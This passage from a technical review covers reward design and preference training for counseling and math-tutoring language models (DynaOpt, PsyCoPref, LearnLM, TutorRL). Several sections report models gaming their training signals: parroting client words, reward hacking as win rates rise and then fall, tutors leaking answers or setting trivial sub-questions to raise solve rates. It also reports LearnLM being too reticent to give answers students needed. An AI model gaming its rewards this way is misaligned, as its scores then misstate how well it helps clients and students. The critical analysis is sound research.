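If a reply earns 0.8 and the average is 0.7, the factor in front of the logarithm is −0.1, so lowering the loss makes that reply more likely. This is close to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. It also improves on PARTNER's running average. Each reply is compared only with other replies to the same client, so a client statement that is easy to reflect doesn't make every reply to it look good. The last term penalizes drift from the starting model $p_0$. Min and colleagues print it with a minus sign, but the penalty they describe requires a plus.

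The remaining problem was how much weight to give each reward. Sharma and colleagues had tried three values for each weight and kept the best combination throughout training. DynaOpt adjusts the weights during training using a *multi-armed bandit*, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns which ones pay. The options are called arms, after slot machines. DynaOpt has four: raise the weight on reflection, on fluency or on coherence, or do nothing. Every arm $i$ has its own weight $a_i$, separate from the reward weights, which determines how often the bandit picks it. With $K$ arms, the probability is:

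$$p(i) = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{a_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} a_j} + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

The setting $\gamma$ guarantees every arm some chance. If the bandit picks one of the three rewards, its weight $w_i$ in the total reward grows:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{K\,p(i)}\right)$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.4, all four arms are equally likely, and the bandit picks reflection. The reflection weight is multiplied by $e^{0.4}$, or 1.49. After the three weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the reflection weight rises from 0.33 to 0.43 and the other two drop to 0.29 each.

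The model then trains for a while with the new weights and writes replies to the validation statements. The bandit's payoff $g$ is the sum of the changes in the three average rewards since the last check, and it updates the arm that the bandit picked:

$$a_i \leftarrow a_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\gamma\,g}{K\,p(i)}\right)$$

The bandit becomes more likely to pick reflection again if the rewards improved and less likely if they got worse, and the cycle repeats. But a bad result does not undo the increase in the reflection weight, which stays at 0.43 until the bandit raises a different weight. A variant, C-DynaOpt, also gives the bandit the current weights and scores as input before it chooses.

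Min and colleagues compared both versions with four alternatives. The first was trained only to imitate the human replies, and all the other models started from it. "Round" trained on one reward at a time in a fixed rotation, and DORB, an older method, used a bandit to choose which single reward to train on. The fourth gave the three rewards equal weight throughout. The table shows the change relative to the imitation model, averaged over five runs. The models were not rewarded for edit rate, which measures how far a reply departs from the client's wording, or for diversity, which measures how varied the wording of the replies is.

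| Method | Reflection | Fluency | Coherence | Edit rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | −5.0% | +11.4% | +5.5% | −8.8% | −0.2% |
| DORB | −3.0% | +9.5% | +5.4% | −7.0% | −0.1% |
| Equal weights | +4.5% | +8.1% | +5.4% | −6.3% | −0.2% |
| C-DynaOpt | +6.1% | +8.7% | +5.0% | −5.8% | −0.5% |
| DynaOpt | +7.8% | +7.0% | +5.0% | −4.9% | −0.6% |

Training on one reward at a time made the reflections worse than imitation alone. Combining the rewards worked better, and all three improved whether the weights were equal or set by a bandit. Compared with equal weights, the bandit scored about 3 points higher on reflection and about 1 point lower on fluency.

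### What two experts thought

Two experts in motivational interviewing then rated a sample of 100 generated reflections. They gave 0 for no reflection, 1 for a simple reflection and 2 for a complex one. Min and colleagues converted these ratings to a scale on which a simple reflection scores 50. The automatic scores in this table come from the same training run.

| Method | Reflection: scorer | Reflection: experts | Coherence: classifier | Coherence: experts |
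|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORB | 64.2 | 25.3 | 86.9 | 62.8 |
| Equal weights | 69.4 | 28.3 | 86.5 | 62.5 |
| C-DynaOpt | 74.1 | 29.9 | 86.4 | 63.7 |
| DynaOpt | 73.5 | 32.1 | 86.4 | 63.6 |

The experts ranked the methods by reflection in nearly the same order as the scorer, which is some evidence that the scorer gives better models higher scores. But DynaOpt's lead over equal weights is less than 4 points, which could easily be chance in a sample this small.

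The scores differ much more in level than in ranking. In the 2022 course, a score of 70 or more counted as a complex reflection, so DynaOpt's average reply would have counted as one. The experts' average of 32 is well below the value of a simple reflection, so at least 36 percent of their ratings must have been 0, meaning no reflection.

The scorer seems to rate machine-written replies too highly, perhaps because it was trained only on replies that people wrote. Overtraining on the reward is probably not the main reason for the gap between scorer and experts, because the gap is 41 points for DynaOpt and 39 points for DORB, whose reflection scores generally fell in training. The scorer can still be useful for comparing replies, which is all that self-critical training requires, but its scores are weak evidence of whether a model reflects well.

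### Repeating the client's words

The easiest way to produce a simple reflection is to copy the client's words. If a client says, "Every time I quit smoking I gain weight," the reply "Every time you quit smoking you gain weight" changes two words out of eight. The reply is fluent and clearly on topic, and it at least resembles a simple reflection, so none of DynaOpt's three rewards discourages it. PARTNER's mutual-information reward wouldn't discourage copying either, because a reply that repeats the post makes the post very easy to predict.

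Edit rate was meant to detect such copying, and it fell under every method that used reinforcement learning. The rewards meant to keep the replies sensible may have encouraged copying more than the reflection score did. The methods that gained most on reflection lost least on edit rate, while Round gained most on fluency and copied most. A comparison of only five methods is weak evidence, but repeating the client's own words is a safe way to produce fluent, relevant text.

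The sample outputs show how hard it is to distinguish a useful reflection from repetition. A teenager whose parents refuse to arrange family therapy asks, "Is there any way I can get out of this myself?" C-DynaOpt replied, "You're questioning if there's any way you can get out of this situation," which adds nothing. The human-written simple reflection, "You're tired of your parents not taking action," is also close to the teenager's own words, but it picks out the complaint behind the question, which an edit rate can't measure. DORB's reply departed further from the teenager's words but got the facts backwards, describing the parents as fed up with the family's inaction.

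In *Towards In-Context Non-Expert Evaluation of Reflection Generation for Counselling Conversations*, Wu, Balloccu and colleagues (2022) call the fault *parroting*, which they define as repeating part of the conversation in an unnatural way. They distinguish it from natural repetition, such as repeating a client's words to affirm them. In their example, the therapist has already said that the client doesn't want to let her baby down, and the client has agreed. The model then repeats the therapist's remark. A scorer given only the client's last message, "No," could not detect the repetition.

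People also disagree about what counts as parroting. In *Are Experts Needed?* (Wu, Balloccu and colleagues, 2023), nine experts in motivational interviewing and nine laypeople judged reflections by the language model GPT-3. The laypeople marked 19 percent of them as parroting and the experts only 7 percent, probably because experts regard some repetition as good practice. When one expert called a reflection parroting, another expert agreed in only 11 percent of cases, compared with 45 percent among the laypeople. A penalty based on expert labels would therefore be noisy, and it might permit replies that seem like parroting to clients, most of whom are laypeople.

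### One message and no answer

All of these systems worked on a single reply, and nobody measured how the person receiving it responded. That was reasonable for their purpose. Sharma and colleagues wanted to help peer supporters, and Min and colleagues recommended their models for coaching trainees and advised against using them in treatment. A trainee can discard a bad suggestion more easily than a client in distress can.

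The results are narrow evidence about counseling, though. *PAIR-SAFE* (2026), a later system that checks a chatbot's replies as it writes them, tested its judge on whole conversations because that is mainly how coders assess motivational interviewing. A ratio of reflections to questions can't be calculated from one message. A model rewarded only for reflecting also can't learn when a question would be better.

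The client's missing answer matters even for a single reflection. PAIR's training does not favor reflecting a client's wish to quit smoking over reflecting how smoking calms them, although that choice can lead to change talk or to sustain talk, as in the study of patients with schizophrenia. Only the client's next message would show which one followed. In a 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues did evaluate their counselor on whole sessions, and counted a session as a success if the counselor brought out the client's motivation to change.

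## Preference training on single turns, 2024 to mid-2025

Counseling rewards in the early 2020s depended on purpose-built scorers. By 2024, researchers could instead give a general model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 a written rubric and ask it to score replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then let them train much larger models, typically with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on the resulting preference pairs.

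*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), a later paper in the same line of work, points out that imitating good tutoring gives developers little direct control over trade-offs, such as how detailed a hint can be before it reveals the answer. Preference pairs offer more control because they can show the model one hint that reveals the answer and one that doesn't. What the model learns to avoid then depends on which messages the researchers reject.

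### Choosing what to reject

In *Improving Socratic Question Generation using Data Augmentation and Preference Optimization*, Ashok Kumar and Lan (2024) had GPT-4 write deliberately bad questions for conversations in which an instructor helps a novice programmer find a bug by asking questions. In one conversation, the student's program should return the largest numbers in a list, but it calls `pop()`, which removes the item at a given position, instead of `remove()`, which removes a given value. The student already suspects `pop()`. The table shows one of the instructor's questions and the four kinds of bad question.

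| Question | Use in training |
|---|---|
| Asks the student to explain what line 5 does | Preferred |
| Asks what happens if the list is empty | Rejected as irrelevant |
| Asks again what the issue might be | Rejected as repeated |
| Asks whether `pop()` is the right way to remove the largest number | Rejected as too direct |
| Asks whether the student has considered `remove()` | Rejected as premature |

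With a second prompt, GPT-4 checked the supposedly bad questions and discarded 28 percent of them, nearly all because they were good. The final dataset had 2,500 pairs.

The gains were small. When the model wrote five questions at a time, their word overlap with the instructors' questions was 18.3 out of 100 after DPO and 17.1 after imitation alone. There was no gain when it wrote only one. Overlap is also a weak measure of quality. In earlier tests on the same conversations, one way of prompting GPT-4 had the lowest overlap but produced the best questions according to a manual analysis. Ashok Kumar and Lan did no human evaluation of their own model. Since people wrote all the preferred questions and GPT-4 wrote all the rejected ones, the model could reduce the loss partly by sounding less like GPT-4.

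By contrast, Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) always preferred GPT-4's replies in *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*. Their biology tutor fills in three codes before each message: how good the student's answer was, what action to take, and whether the current subproblem is finished. GPT-4 and a smaller model trained to imitate it both replied to the same simulated student. Whenever their codes differed, the researchers marked GPT-4's reply as preferred, assuming that GPT-4 was the better teacher.

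Preference training raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's codes that matched GPT-4's from 64 to 77 percent. With imitation alone, the match fell from 75 percent at the start of a conversation to 60 percent by the eighth exchange, but with preference training it stayed around 75 percent. However, the preference-trained models had learned from 600 more conversations, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. The test also scored only the codes, not the messages that students would read.

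Sonkar and colleagues also measured the perplexity of hints and of premature solutions. A lower perplexity means that the model is more likely to write that text.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Hint after a wrong answer | Premature solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.02 | 2.04 |
| After imitation | 1.77 | 2.44 |
| After DPO | 1.70 | 2.45 |

The gap between the two columns grew from 0.02 to 0.67 with imitation, and DPO then raised it only to 0.75. For the study's two other models, most of the increase also came during imitation. Preference training seems to have helped more with choosing the right action late in a conversation than with the basic habit of giving hints.

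*Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a rubric to score feedback on wrong answers to multiple-choice math questions. GPT-4 answered five yes-or-no questions about each feedback message: whether it was correct, avoided revealing the answer, suggested what to do next, diagnosed the mistake and had a positive tone. A message's score was the share of the five criteria it met, except that any message with a false statement scored 0. Without that exception, a message with a false statement that met the other four criteria would score 0.8.

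For each wrong answer, the researchers compared a teacher's message with up to three written by language models and made a pair wherever the scores differed. They also used a teacher's feedback on a different wrong answer to the same question as a rejected message. Such feedback contains the right numbers and sounds correct, but it addresses a mistake this student didn't make. PAIR's developers had used mismatched reflections for the same purpose. In this study, the mismatched messages raised the share of correct feedback from 70 to 77 percent, as judged by GPT-4.

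GPT-4's labels matched human raters' labels 76 percent of the time on average. Its most serious weakness was accepting feedback that sounded convincing but misidentified the student's error, especially when checking the feedback required a calculation.

### LearnLM and instructions from teachers

Google used human raters to train LearnLM, a tutoring model based on its Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to *LearnLM* (2024), schools and education companies disagreed too much about good tutoring for one definition to suit them all. Google therefore began each training conversation with its own instructions, such as not to reveal the answer. Raters judged the model's messages by how well they followed those instructions, so the teacher or developer who writes the instructions in effect also writes the rubric. A reward model trained on these judgments then scored messages during reinforcement learning.

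The team mixed this data into Gemini's ordinary training so that the model could learn to tutor without losing its other skills. Imitation somewhat improved its ability to follow teaching instructions, and reinforcement learning improved it much more.

To test LearnLM, education experts played students in 49 scenarios, and other experts read the conversations. The readers preferred LearnLM to the original Gemini 1.5 Pro, with an average preference strength of 13 percent on a seven-point scale. The experts who had played the students had no substantial preference. One of them found LearnLM "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed an answer.

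Google then added this kind of training to its main Gemini models, and the same split appeared in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). Educators playing students rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o equally for helping them reach their learning goals, and one educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it." But experts who read the same conversations favored Gemini.

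Raters who watch a lesson thus reward withholding answers more than raters who take the lesson themselves. Neither group's ratings measure how much a student would learn. The LearnLM team said it was unclear how well its rubric results translate into learning. A later classroom trial began to test this with real students.

### Adding the student's next answer

In their 2025 study of tutoring dialogues, Scarlatos and colleagues tried to include the student's progress in the reward. They worked with MathDial, a collection of conversations about math word problems in which crowdworkers play the tutor and the language model GPT-3.5 plays a student who has made a mistake. For each tutor turn, they collected four candidate messages:

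- the human tutor's original message
- a message by GPT-4o, with the scoring criteria in its prompt
- a message by Llama 3.1 8B, with a generic prompt to act as a math tutor
- a message by the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, with the same generic prompt

The mix was deliberate, because DPO learns from contrast. GPT-4o mostly supplied good examples and the smallest model mostly supplied bad ones.

GPT-4o also judged each message on six items: accuracy, progress, identifying the error, giving a useful hint, withholding the final answer, and encouragement. It then gave an overall score from 1 to 10, which became the rubric part of the reward.

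The other part came from LLMKT, a predictor that Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, had built to estimate what a student knows from the conversation so far. GPT-4o first labeled the student replies in existing dialogues as correct or incorrect and listed the math skills that each tutor question required. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to estimate, for each of the $K$ skills in a question, the probability $\hat z_k$ that the student has mastered it. The predicted chance of a correct reply is the average:

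$$\hat y = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat z_k$$

The predictor averages its estimates for the skills a question needs, so estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 give a prediction of 0.6. Multiplying them would give 0.27, which treats each skill as indispensable, but averaging worked better in practice. Given one correct reply and one incorrect reply, the predictor assigns the correct one a higher probability about 76 percent of the time.

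The score of a message combines the predicted chance of a correct reply, $y$, with the rubric score, $r$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\, r$$

In an example from Scarlatos and colleagues, Chloe buys strawberries for $50 a dozen and sells them for $30 a half dozen. The student works out that a dozen sells for $60 but calls this the profit. The table applies the formula to three possible replies, with the judge's 1-to-10 scores divided by 10.

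| Tutor's next message | $y$ | $r$ | $s$ at $\lambda = 0$ | $s$ at $\lambda = 0.25$ | $s$ at $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutor: says the strawberries cost money too, and to try again | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o: works out the $5 profit per half dozen and asks for the total | 0.59 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Trained model: asks what $50 divided by 2 is, to find the cost of a half dozen | 0.84 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

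The rubric alone gives the last two messages the same score. GPT-4o's message gets full marks although it solves half the problem for the student, perhaps because the withholding item covers only the final answer. At a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the easier question scores about 0.12 higher, enough to pass the 0.1 threshold and form a pair. At 0.25 the difference is only 0.06, so the comparison would not be used in training. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore affects which comparisons the model learns from as well as which message scores higher.

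With $\lambda$ set to 0.5, the 3,080 tutor turns in the training set produced 9,662 pairs, about half the possible number. Llama 3.1 8B was first trained to imitate GPT-4o's messages, then trained on these pairs. The table compares the resulting model with human tutors and other models on the test set.

| Source of messages | Predicted chance of a correct reply | Rubric score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
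| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted with the criteria | 0.43 | 7.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitating human tutors | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitating GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitating GPT-4o and then DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

DPO raised the predicted chance of a correct reply from 0.47 to 0.65 and brought the rubric score almost level with that of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The trained model did this mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks. It was also more likely than the others to ask the student a question instead of giving an instruction.

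Raising $\lambda$ generally increased predicted correctness and lowered the rubric score, except at the extremes. Raising it from 0.75 to 1 did not increase predicted correctness, and lowering it from 0.25 to 0 reduced the rubric score, even though the rubric then determined the whole reward. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that including a little of each signal helps with the other. Another possible reason is that good messages often have equal rubric scores, so a reward based only on the rubric leaves fewer pairs to learn from.

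### Training and testing with the same predictor

The 0.65 figure has the same weakness as PARTNER's empathy gains, because the predictor that measured it also helped choose the training pairs. Suppose three messages each give the student a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, but the predictor wrongly estimates the chances at 40, 50 and 60 percent. The pairs will favor the message rated at 60 percent, and training will make messages like it more common. If the same predictor is then used to test the model, the predictor's errors will look like an improvement.

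The predictor's accuracy on MathDial doesn't rule this out. It was reasonably accurate on messages by human tutors, but training moves the tutor model toward messages that human tutors rarely write. GPT-3.5 also plays the students in MathDial, so the accuracy figure measures how well the predictor anticipates a language model's responses as a student.

A simulated student is a poor substitute for a real one. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated replies with those of real middle school students. Where a student had made a mistake, a prompted GPT-4.1 made the same mistake only about 2 percent of the time. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate real students did so 7 percent of the time. Preference training on the average of seven measures of realism, including this one, then lowered the rate to 5 percent but improved or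 preserved the other six. The researchers warn that a model can learn to exploit errors in automated scores like these, and recommend evaluation by human experts whenever the scores are also used as rewards.

The 2025 study included a small human evaluation. Two university students compared three candidate messages at each of 50 points in 10 dialogues. They ranked the messages by how likely each was to get a correct reply and scored them on the rubric.

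| Source of messages | Average rank | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 2.12 | 7.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.13 | 8.07 |
| Trained model | 1.75 | 8.55 |

The trained model's lead was statistically significant on both measures, which is some independent evidence in its favor. But the two raters' rankings hardly agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.06) or with the predictor (0.08). Their rubric scores agreed only slightly better, at 0.15. So the evaluation suggests that people like the trained model's messages a little more on average, but it doesn't confirm that the predictor can identify which message will get a correct reply.

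Even with a perfect predictor, the model could get more correct replies by asking easier questions. Asking a confused student what 50 divided by 2 is may be the right amount of help, but the tutor has then done the planning for a student who needs to learn that profit means subtracting the cost. The rubric only partly prevents this, since an easy question can meet all six of its items. Scarlatos and colleagues did not test the model with real students, and they list performance on a test after the dialogue as future work.

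### Why human tutors score so low

The human tutors scored more than two points below both GPT-4o and the trained model on the rubric. They scored 99 percent on accuracy and 97 percent on withholding the answer, but only about half of their messages contained a useful hint or encouragement. Some of the low scores are probably deserved, because many messages just told the student to try again and a few tutors became frustrated.

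The comparison was also uneven, because GPT-4o had the criteria in its prompt and the human tutors had never seen them. Teachers, not just crowdworkers, have also scored lower than a model. In the 2024 feedback study by Scarlatos and colleagues, messages that math teachers had already sent to real students scored 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4's messages.

Nearly nine tenths of that gap comes from two items, suggestions and a positive tone. GPT-4 judged tone poorly, recognizing only 28 percent of the messages that human raters considered positive. Its own feedback also tended to be vague about the student's mistake, which protected its score because specific feedback is more likely to be marked incorrect.

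Scoring one message at a time adds to the disadvantage. A tutor can ask a short question now, give a hint two turns later and offer praise at the end, but under the rubric each message needs most of these to score well.

The 2025 results for the two imitation models suggest that the rubric score has little to do with the student's next answer. The model that imitated human tutors scored 4.73 on the rubric and the one that imitated GPT-4o scored 8.93, yet the predicted chance of a correct reply was 0.47 for both. Either the rubric rewards qualities that don't help with the next answer, or the predictor misses their benefits, and only data from students could settle which. Until then, a model that outscores human tutors on such a rubric follows the rubric better but may not teach better.

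### PsyCoPref: seven principles for a counselor's reply

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, applied the same approach to counseling on a larger scale. They collected 26,483 messages describing clients' problems, mostly from public datasets, and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 20, reply to each one. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles, which the researchers had developed with experts in social work and psychiatry:

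- empathy
- relevance to the client's own situation
- clarity and conciseness
- avoidance of harmful language
- encouraging the client to explore their thoughts and feelings
- supporting the client's autonomy and confidence
- sensitivity to how ready the client is to change

The last three come from counseling theory and overlap with motivational interviewing. The first four would suit almost any chatbot.

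A reply's overall score is the unweighted average of its seven scores, so high scores elsewhere can easily outweigh harmful language. A reply with the lowest score for safety and the highest on everything else averages 4.4 and would beat a harmless reply that scores 3 throughout. The 2024 feedback rubric prevented the equivalent problem by giving incorrect messages a score of 0. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights should ideally depend on the clinical case.

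Two responses formed a training pair only if their scores differed by at least one full point. The resulting dataset, PsyCoPref, has 34,329 training pairs. Two professional therapists judged a sample of 200 pairs. They agreed with each other on 87 percent of them and with GPT-4o's preference on 88.5 percent on average. Agreement was far higher than in the tutoring study, partly because the one-point minimum removed the close comparisons on which people are most likely to disagree.

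Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on the pairs. These models picked GPT-4o's preferred reply in about 98 percent of the test pairs, compared with 87 percent for a leading general-purpose reward model almost nine times the size. The new models also agreed with GPT-4o more often than the therapists did. The two agreement rates come from different samples, but the gap suggests that the reward models learned some of GPT-4o's preferences that therapists don't share.

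The qualities that make a good counseling reply differ from those that make a generally helpful one. A reward model trained on 10,000 counseling pairs had 74.5 percent accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, while one trained on 10,000 general pairs had 88.8 percent. A model trained on 5,000 pairs of each kind reached 89.6 percent on RewardBench and lost only half a point on the counseling test.

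### Training on the model's own replies

The replies in the PsyCoPref pairs come from other models, so they may not contain the faults of the model in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used iterative DPO. The model in training writes eight replies to each client message, the reward model ranks them, and the best and worst become a new pair. The model is trained on these pairs, then writes new replies for the next round. Each round uses 6,400 client messages.

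GPT-4o compared the trained models' replies with its own, using the seven principles. The table shows how often it preferred Llama 3.1 8B's replies.

| Llama 3.1 8B | No length limit | Similar length to GPT-4o's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DPO on the stored pairs | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| Iterative DPO | 87.0% | 77.0% |

Without a length limit, the model trained on stored pairs seems far better than GPT-4o, but it only ties when replies are similar in length. Longer replies have more room to show empathy, ask questions and mention the client's strengths, so they can score well on several principles at once. The iterative model still won 77 percent of the comparisons at similar length, which is more convincing than a win without a length limit.

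Training on stored pairs was also less stable. In a separate comparison, the win rate against GPT-4o rose and then fell as training continued. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, where the model exploits flaws in the training signal. Training on the model's own replies avoided the decline, but a single round was much less effective than repeated rounds, so the benefit depends on collecting new replies as the model changes.

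As in the tutoring study, GPT-4o both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, but the human check was stronger. The two therapists compared 200 pairs of replies in shuffled order, half of them with the length limit. They agreed with GPT-4o's judgments 82.5 percent of the time and preferred the iterative model overall, both with and without the limit. Without the limit, they found its replies less clear than GPT-4o's.

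The therapists' approval still covers only the qualities described in the principles. One test client had spent a winter afraid that people were trying to poison them and that relatives would kill them, and suspected that this was more than anxiety. The iterative model acknowledged the distress, asked about other symptoms and offered grounding techniques. Zhang and colleagues present this reply as better than GPT-4o's because it is more detailed and empathetic. Neither reply suggests a medical assessment, although persistent fears of this kind can be a sign of psychosis. None of the seven principles covers whether a client needs specialist care, so a reply gains little from recommending it. The researchers intend the replies as drafts for therapists, who could add that advice.

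The other weakness, which the tutoring rubrics share, is that the model gains nothing by saving a question for later, because the client in PsyCoPref never replies. In one example, the client panics over decisions. The iterative model replied with ten questions, an exercise and several pieces of reassurance, while GPT-4o asked four questions. A client in a real session could hardly answer ten questions at once, and a counselor would normally ask one or two and wait.

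## Training tutors over whole conversations with a simulated student, 2025 to mid-2026

A tutor can only get credit for saving a question for later if training continues the conversation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a simulated student to continue it, in a system that later papers call TutorRL. The system needed no human labels beyond math problems with known answers, and each training run cost about $400.

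### How TutorRL scores a dialogue

The tutor started as Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Llama 3.1 8B played the student, with instructions to act like one, accept guidance and expect a test at the end. Many of its mistakes were probably genuine, because the researchers chose problems that it solved in only 1 to 60 percent of attempts, averaging 25 percent without help. The untrained tutor averaged 66 percent, so it often had to teach problems that it couldn't reliably solve.

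About half of the dialogues opened with the student's attempt at a solution, and the rest with a message from the tutor. Each dialogue ran for at most 16 turns, and then the student wrote eight full solutions with the whole conversation in its context. The share of correct solutions is the solve rate, $r_{\text{sol}}$.

A judge, Qwen2.5-14B, then read the dialogue with two different prompts:

- With the leakage prompt, it rejects a tutor who gives the full answer at the start, reveals all the key steps in one message, or walks through the solution without involving the student.
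- With the helpfulness prompt, it looks only at style. It rejects overly long messages, tutors who do most of the talking, unnatural exchanges, cut-off messages and any switch out of English.

The judge gives two verdicts for each of two prompts and accepts a dialogue only if all four are favorable. A leak therefore has to get past two checks, but any one of the four verdicts can wrongly reject a good dialogue. If each verdict on a good dialogue were wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the judge would reject about a third of good dialogues.

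Neither of the judge's prompts includes a check of the tutor's math. In one dialogue that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as good guidance, the problem describes someone who gets 9 by pressing a calculator's square-root key instead of its square key. The number entered was therefore 81, and the square key would have given 6,561. The trained tutor says the correct answer is 81, claims it isn't giving the answer away, and praises the student for repeating 81. The solve rate would still penalize this dialogue.

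### Setting the price of a rejection

The reward combines the solve rate with the verdict:

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda$$

Here $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 for an accepted dialogue and 0 for a rejected one, so a rejection subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward. Suppose the student solves the problem in 75 percent of attempts after one tutor tells them the answer, and in 25 percent after another tutor guides them.

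| Dialogue | Solve rate | Verdict | Reward at $\lambda = 0.25$ | Reward at $\lambda = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the answer | 0.75 | Rejected | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Guides the student | 0.25 | Accepted | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The tutor earns a higher reward by telling the student the answer whenever doing so raises the solve rate by more than $\lambda$, so these two dialogues would tie at $\lambda = 0.5$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, a rejected dialogue cannot outscore an accepted one.

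Even a large penalty has no effect when the judge rejects all eight dialogues in a GRPO group. Each dialogue loses the same $\lambda$, which cancels when training subtracts the group's average. The tutor then learns from the solve rates alone, which favor the most effective way of telling. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a "hard" version in which every rejected dialogue gets $-\lambda$ regardless of its solve rate. If the judge rejects all eight, their rewards are equal and the tutor learns nothing from them.

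### The trade-off between solving and leaking

Google's Gemma 3 27B, a model from another company, judged leakage in the tests on 500 new problems. It used the training judge's leakage prompt, so it could catch that judge's mistakes but not flaws in the prompt's definition of a leak.

The pedagogy score in the table comes from a reward model in *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) that was trained to score questions and hints higher than giving away the answer. TutorRL's training did not use this model. The gain is the rise in the student's solve rate, in percentage points.

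| Tutor | Gain | Leakage | Pedagogy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TutorRL, $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| TutorRL, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| TutorRL, $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| TutorRL, $\lambda = 1$ | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| TutorRL, $\lambda = 1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| TutorRL, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| TutorRL, hard version, $\lambda = 1$ | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
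| TutorRL without the solve rate | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitating accepted dialogues | 8.9 | 36.0% | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preference training on stored dialogues | 16.4 | 35.6% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.3 | 46.6% | −1.5 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 1.5 | 2.6% | 5.9 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

With no penalty, the tutor leaked the solution in nine dialogues out of ten. The student's solve rate rose to about 61 percent, close to the tutor's own 66 percent, as would be expected if the student was mostly copying. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the leakage and reduced the student's gain by only 5 points. At 1.5, the tutor rarely leaked the solution, and the student still made more than half of the original gain.

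The tutor leaked 8 points more at a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ than at 0.75, a gap too large to be chance in a test of 500 problems. The gap probably reflects variation between training runs, so a developer can't count on a given $\lambda$ to produce a given amount of leakage.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe their tutors as lying on a *Pareto frontier*, the set of tutors for which less leakage is possible only with less gain. Several of them do, but the tutor with no penalty does not, because DeepSeek V3, a much larger model given only a tutoring prompt, produced a bigger gain and leaked about half as often.

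A tutor trained with only the judge's verdicts as its reward, without the solve rate, helped the student less than the untrained model did. Yet its pedagogy score was 3.9, the same as that of the $\lambda = 0.75$ tutor, which produced more than three times the gain.

Google's LearnLM models were a more extreme case: they had the highest pedagogy scores and hardly ever revealed answers, but they barely raised the solve rate. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may avoid revealing answers too strictly when a student needs more direct help. It may simply have been following the tutor's prompt, which forbade revealing the answer at any point, because Google had trained it to follow teaching instructions.

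Training on the tutor's own current dialogues also seems to have mattered. The researchers used the judges to select about 14,000 dialogues for imitation and 36,000 pairs of dialogues for a multi-turn form of DPO. Neither method reduced leakage below the untrained model's level.

The gain is a weak measure of learning, however, because the test repeats the tutored problem. Tutors trained with a low penalty sometimes exploited this by giving away parts of the answer, such as by asking for 2 + 3. Even when the tutor gives nothing away, the student can copy its own finished work from the dialogue, so the solve rate mainly shows whether the conversation reached the solution. In October 2026, Macina and colleagues retested TutorRL and trained new tutors with the tutor's words hidden from the student during the test.

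### TutorRL on MathTutorBench

The MathTutorBench reward model scores one tutor message at a time. When tested on real online tutoring in which an expert had revised a novice's messages, it usually scored the expert's version higher. The benchmark reports a *win rate*, which is how often the reward model scores a model's message higher than the one a human teacher wrote at the same point. A high win rate doesn't show that a hint suited the particular student, and neither does a rubric point for withholding the answer.

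Other tasks measure whether the tutor can solve problems and understand a student's work. In the table, "after a wrong attempt" means the model must find the right answer after reading a student's incorrect one. The last column gives the win rate when the prompt lists good teaching practices, such as asking guiding questions.

| Model | Solves the problem | Solves it after a wrong attempt | Win rate | Win rate with teaching instructions |
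|---|---|---|---|---|
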